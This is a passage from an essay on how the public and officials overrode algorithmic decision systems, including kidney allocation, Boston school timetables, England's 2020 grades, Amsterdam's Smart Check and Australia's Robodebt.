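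When professionals allocate kidneys out of sequence, they can defeat a rule that the public helped to make. The rule counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, partly to reduce racial disparities. Out-of-sequence kidneys went to people who had spent about two years less on dialysis, and fewer of those people were Black. No committee voted for that result, and patients had no chance to comment on it. Each organisation made decisions about one kidney at a time, often for reasons that seemed good that night, but together they changed who received more than a fifth of the deceased-donor kidneys transplanted in 2024.

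### The government's response

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, intervened to enforce the existing rule. In a directive of 21 February, HRSA (2025) rejected the organisations' main legal defence. Federal regulations let a hospital give an organ to another suitable patient if the intended recipient can't use it and the organ would otherwise be wasted. But procurement organisations can't use this exception, which applies only to hospitals and only when a particular organ is at risk. A general wish to avoid waste isn't enough.

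The directive also raised a concern about favouritism. Members of the network's standards committee had been troubled by how many organs went out of sequence to a local hospital that had business ties to the head of a procurement organisation. Staff were making some offers by phone and text message, which the network could not audit. HRSA told the network to write a plan for making its members comply, define what counts as an offer, publish its trials of faster placement, and propose a way for the public to see how often patients lose their turn.

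By May, HRSA (2025) had concluded that there were too many cases to review individually. It told the standards committee to look for patterns at each organisation instead, and ordered a public dashboard. The network then agreed to define an organ as out of sequence if someone offers, accepts or transplants it in a way that departs from the list and isn't consistent with policy. A kidney that a donor's family directs to a particular person, for example, isn't out of sequence, because policy allows directed donation.

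The dashboard opened on 27 August 2025 and shows patterns by organisation and over time. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that 19% of all deceased-donor transplants, not only kidneys, skipped patients in 2024. The dashboard's figure for June 2025 was 15.2%. Since the decline began before the dashboard opened, publishing the data can't have caused all of it. The February directive and the newspaper coverage that spring are more likely causes.

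These figures depend on the accuracy of the underlying records. In December, HRSA (2025) warned about a practice called an open offer, in which a hospital accepts a kidney for one patient and then gives it to another. The procurement organisation then changes the answer recorded for the first patient from "yes" to "no". This makes it look as if the first patient's surgeons turned the kidney down, so an auditor would see no override. HRSA also found "yes" and "no" answers that had later become "bypass", and "no" answers that had become "yes". It found these changes in the raw data, which keep earlier answers, whereas the final record keeps only the latest.

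Other overrides are hard to find because of how staff enter them. About 7% of the skipped offers that Yu and colleagues counted were coded "other" with a typed note, so the researchers had to search the notes for words such as "expedited" and "aggressive". OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) says that organisations have 30 days to enter the patients they skipped. In April, OPTN (2026) reported that a working group had drafted a standard definition of an offer, which would require an electronic record. The group also reported less skipping since 2025, but the summary gives no figure. The 16.8% for the year to October 2025 is still several times the rate in 2020.

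Enforcement alone does not extend the time a hard-to-place kidney can be kept on ice. In January, OPTN (2026) discussed a faster way to place these kidneys while keeping the order of the list. Several hospitals would consider a kidney at the same time, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose surgeons accepted it. Ten hospitals could then answer within an hour, instead of taking up to five and a half hours. By April, the working group had proposed criteria for choosing the kidneys, but some of its wider work was paused or still in development. The network's board had first asked the network to consider a faster route in September 2023, before the year in which organisations skipped the list for 4,595 kidneys.

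## Cases in which the public or its representatives stepped in

In the kidney case, a federal agency intervened to defend a rule the public had helped make. In other cases, the public or its representatives opposed the rule itself. They took anywhere from days to years to act, and what replaced the algorithm was not always better.

### Boston's school timetable

Boston staggers its school day so one bus can serve several schools each morning. A 1990 policy set start times of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 and required schools to rotate among them every five years, but the city never enforced this requirement. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers.

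Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the program they designed to replace this timetable. It gives each school a cost for each possible start time, and each pair of schools a cost that depends on how easily one bus can serve both. It then looks for the timetable with the smallest total:

total cost = Σ c(S, t) + Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)

S and S′ are two schools, and t and t′ are their start times. The program can't try every timetable because there are too many, so it picks a few schools at random, finds their best times while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeats until it can't improve the total.

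After consulting the public, the school district chose the goals for its schedule: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings on buses, all shared fairly. None of these goals accounted for how far a school's start time would move.

The new timetable did very well by its own measures, cutting the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6% and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. But it changed the start time at 84% of the city's 125 schools, in some cases from 9:30 to 7:15. The School Committee had unanimously approved the policy in December 2017, after a consultation that reached about 10,000 people. When families saw the actual times that month, more than 8,000 people signed a petition and five city councillors asked for a delay. The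 district dropped the new times within weeks.

One reading is that the public corrected a bad plan. People can want teenagers to sleep later without agreeing to put a six-year-old on a bus before 7:15, and the consultation had not shown them this trade-off. Some parents faced three different bus schedules. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan because poorer families would find it harder to rearrange their days.

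The other reading is that vocal parents blocked a fairer timetable. Under the old timetable, only 39% of white students had the popular start times between 8:00 and 9:00, and the share was lower in every other racial group. The new one would have given those times to about 54% of every major group. The designers noticed that most of the critics at the decisive meeting came from wealthier areas. Parents at schools with many poor students had also been less likely to answer the district's survey on start times.

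The first reading explains the anger better, but it doesn't justify keeping the old timetable, which was left over from 1990. The program could produce a new one in about half an hour, so officials could have used it to find the best timetable in which no school moved by more than an hour, and shown families how much that limit would reduce fairness and savings. The city gave up savings of up to $15 million a year. It did keep the program's bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road and saved up to $5 million a year. The protest made things worse on the aims the School Committee had approved. Nobody measured how much disruption it spared families, so the overall result is unknown.

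### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic and asked the regulator, Ofqual, for grades that would follow the same pattern as in other years. Teachers estimated a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that a model then predicted how many of each grade a school should get, based on the school's past results and its 2020 students' results in earlier exams.

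Suppose a teacher estimates five As in a class of 20, but the model predicts two. The top two students in the ranking keep their As and the other three drop to a lower grade, however good they are. The model gave more weight to teachers' estimates in small classes, because there was too little data to do anything else.

Teachers' estimates were generous and would have put 65% of A-level grades, which decide university places, at B or above, compared with 51% in 2019. The model lowered 39.1% of the estimates and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Since most students take several subjects, about two thirds of students had at least one grade lowered. Students got these results on 13 August, and four days later, after protests, the authorities let everyone have the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade.

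Ofqual took the decision behind the 2020 reversal on standardised grades, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021*, although ministers usually get the credit or blame. Both had been warned a month earlier, when a parliamentary committee published *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020). Halfon, in *The unconscious bias of standardised grades*, recalls that it raised significant concerns about fairness and transparency. Ofqual's own tests had found the model accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of students in most subjects, but a difference of one grade can lose a student a university place. There was little human review of individual results before they went out, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. The regulators expected appeals to catch the mistakes.

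Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that the model adjusted grades by similar amounts across social groups, although many people believed it put poor students at a disadvantage. At the top grades, it lowered better-off students' results slightly more. But private schools have more classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades. These classes accounted for about 8% of their entries, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges (large state colleges for students over 16). The table shows the share of A-level grades at A or above.

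| | 2019 exams | 2020, model | 2020, after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies (state schools) | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

The model widened the gap between private schools and academies from 20 percentage points to 23, and the reversal widened it a little more. Part of the widening is arithmetic. Private school students cluster near the top grades, so a general rise in grades shows up most in their results.

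Later research on the fairness of the teachers' grades is mixed. In a survey of 300 students from state schools, Anders, Macmillan and colleagues found that those with graduate parents were 17 percentage points more likely to say the teachers' grades were better for them than the model's. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than grades in earlier years but not substantially more biased. The University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects* describes a study of 941,708 university applicants, which found that grades rose most in private schools. Among state schools, those with the most disadvantaged students gained more than average. *Beyond teacher assessed grades* (Tuckett, Perrott and colleagues, 2026) found that the exam cancellations of 2020 and 2021, taken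 together, slightly widened the gap in university access between private and state schools and narrowed the gap between men and women.

The reversal changed which students went to which universities. Bournemouth University's *HE policy update 20th August 2020* (2020) reports an analysis by the admissions service, UCAS, which found that about 15,000 students now met the conditions of their first-choice university, only 7% of whom came from disadvantaged backgrounds. The government lifted its cap on university places on the day of the reversal. By the end of the year, the most selective universities had accepted 7.5% more 18-year-olds than before the grading change, according to Times Higher Education's *Top universities grew intake by 8 per cent after grading shift* (2020).

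The share of A-level grades in England at A or above rose from 25.2% in 2019 to 38.1% in 2020. About a third of the top grades given in 2020 would have been lower by the 2019 standard, but nobody can identify which ones because the exams were not held. In January 2021 the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", and that summer the share reached 44.3%. It had fallen to 26.5% by 2023, after exams had returned, according to EdCentral, and was 28.3% in 2026, according to Ofqual's *Qualification results in England* (2026).

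The reversal made grades much less comparable with those of other years, which was contrary to Ofqual's aim, but it was still defensible. A student who loses a place because of how earlier students at the same school performed has a real grievance, and an appeals service would have had to hear thousands of such cases before term began. The public debate should have happened before results day, because afterwards the only quick remedy was to raise about 280,000 grades at once.

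### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to avoid the kind of discrimination that outsiders later found in Rotterdam's model. Amsterdam's caseworkers chose applications by judgement, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model scored applicants on 15 facts, such as their assets and how many addresses they had, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also pick up the investigators' habits.

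The city had to decide what "fair" meant. It chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
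| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the city's measure, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, closing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city changed how much weight past cases had in training until Western and non-Western applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

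The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected to the model in March 2022 and told the city to stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but carried on. Elected councillors heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it.

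The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model's bias reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Lighthouse Reports found that it also led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method and that the bias test was inconclusive. Neither comparison is reliable because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no caseworkers to compare it with.

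"Inconclusive" is a fair description of the bias test. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large a little less than one time in ten.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. They knew far more than the officials in Boston or England because they had bias tests that the city had planned in advance, the Participation Council's advice and an outside expert's recommendation to stop. The project manager wanted another year of testing, but the model had not shown a benefit that would justify more risk to applicants.

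Amsterdam's decision to go back to its caseworkers is harder to defend, because the city's own tests found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city had spent roughly €500,000 finding out how its staff and the model each treat people, but it acted only on the findings about the model. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

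### Robodebt

Australia had many warnings about Robodebt, which the federal government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. A computer took someone's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a waiter earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses his job and claims a benefit for the other six. The program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when he had no work, and calculate that he owed money. He would then have to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. The invented city made the reverse mistake when it multiplied the cook's monthly pay by twelve.

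Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet omitted their advice. After newspapers reported many complaints in early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated but did not settle whether the scheme was legal. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the rule. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other claimants never heard about the ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in a draft that the department never asked it to finish.

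The government conceded only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The next year it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". It found that individuals could sometimes get a debt cancelled while the rule that created it stayed in force, as in Colorado. The Commission recommended changes so that problems in individual cases could lead to a review of the rule. Departments would have to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions, and agency heads would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. An independent body would be able to audit automated decisions, and outside experts could examine the rules behind them.

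Australia had a democratic override for Robodebt, since ministers could have ended the scheme at any time in its four years. But the government had promised large budget savings from it, and officials who knew about the legal problem had little to gain by raising it. Ending the scheme was an improvement by almost any standard, because much of the money it claimed from people was never owed.

### Licence-plate cameras in two American cities

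Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing cars, and software checks the plates against lists of wanted vehicles. A police officer then decides whether to stop the driver. The cameras also record where everyone else has driven, so the debate is largely about who can search those records.

In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state announced that Flock Safety, which runs license plate cameras across the country, had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. State law restricts the use of this data for immigration enforcement. Evanston, a city next to Chicago, switched off its cameras and moved to end its contract within days. Flock took most of the cameras down, then put them back up without permission, and the city ordered it to remove them again.

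Denver's city council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's contract for Flock surveillance cameras in May 2025, but Mayor Mike Johnston kept the cameras running. That October he agreed to a further extension, which didn't need the council's approval because it cost the city nothing. The council's vote had some effect, since the new terms limited other agencies' access to the data. But the council's power covered only spending on the cameras, so a supplier could avoid a vote by working for free. An ordinance like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires approval for the technology itself, would prevent this.

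Whether either city made the right choice depends on how many crimes the cameras help solve and how often someone misuses the records. Both are hard to count, and misuse goes undetected unless someone audits the searches.

### The overrides nobody hears about

The speed of these decisions had little to do with how good the evidence was.

| | Time to override | What people could see | What came next |
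|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Weeks after the new times came out | Their own school's new time | The timetable from 1990 |
| England | Four days after results | Their own grades, and their friends' | Teachers' grades, unless the model's were higher |
| Amsterdam | About three months after the pilot | Tests of the model and of caseworkers | The caseworkers |
| Robodebt | Almost five years after the first legal warning | One debt at a time | Refunds, and an end to debts based only on averages |

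Boston and England acted fastest because thousands of families got bad news on the same day and could compare it. Robodebt's letters reached people separately, and many assumed the mistake was their own. This is another reason to publish results by group. The comparison is only suggestive, since the cases also differ in country, stakes and the wealth of the people affected.

Five cases can't show how often overrides go well, because they are not a fair sample. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* acknowledges that earlier reporting on these systems, including its own, covered the worst ones. Suppose councils change 100 decision rules in a year, 90 of them for the better. If newspapers report all ten failures but only nine of the successes, readers will conclude that councils fail about half the time. The bias can also run the other way. A council that drops a useful tool may never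 learn that this was a mistake, because nobody can point to the people the tool would have helped.

A single case can disprove a general claim. England shows that the authorities can stop a national algorithm in four days, and Amsterdam shows that returning to human judgement doesn't necessarily remove a bias. Robodebt shows that people can win individual appeals for years without getting a bad rule changed.

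To find out how often each of these things happens, researchers would have to follow every system on a list compiled before the results were known. The Dutch register could be such a list if agencies had to record who ended a system, why, and what replaced it. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check gives only an end date, September 2023, two months before the alderman announced his decision.
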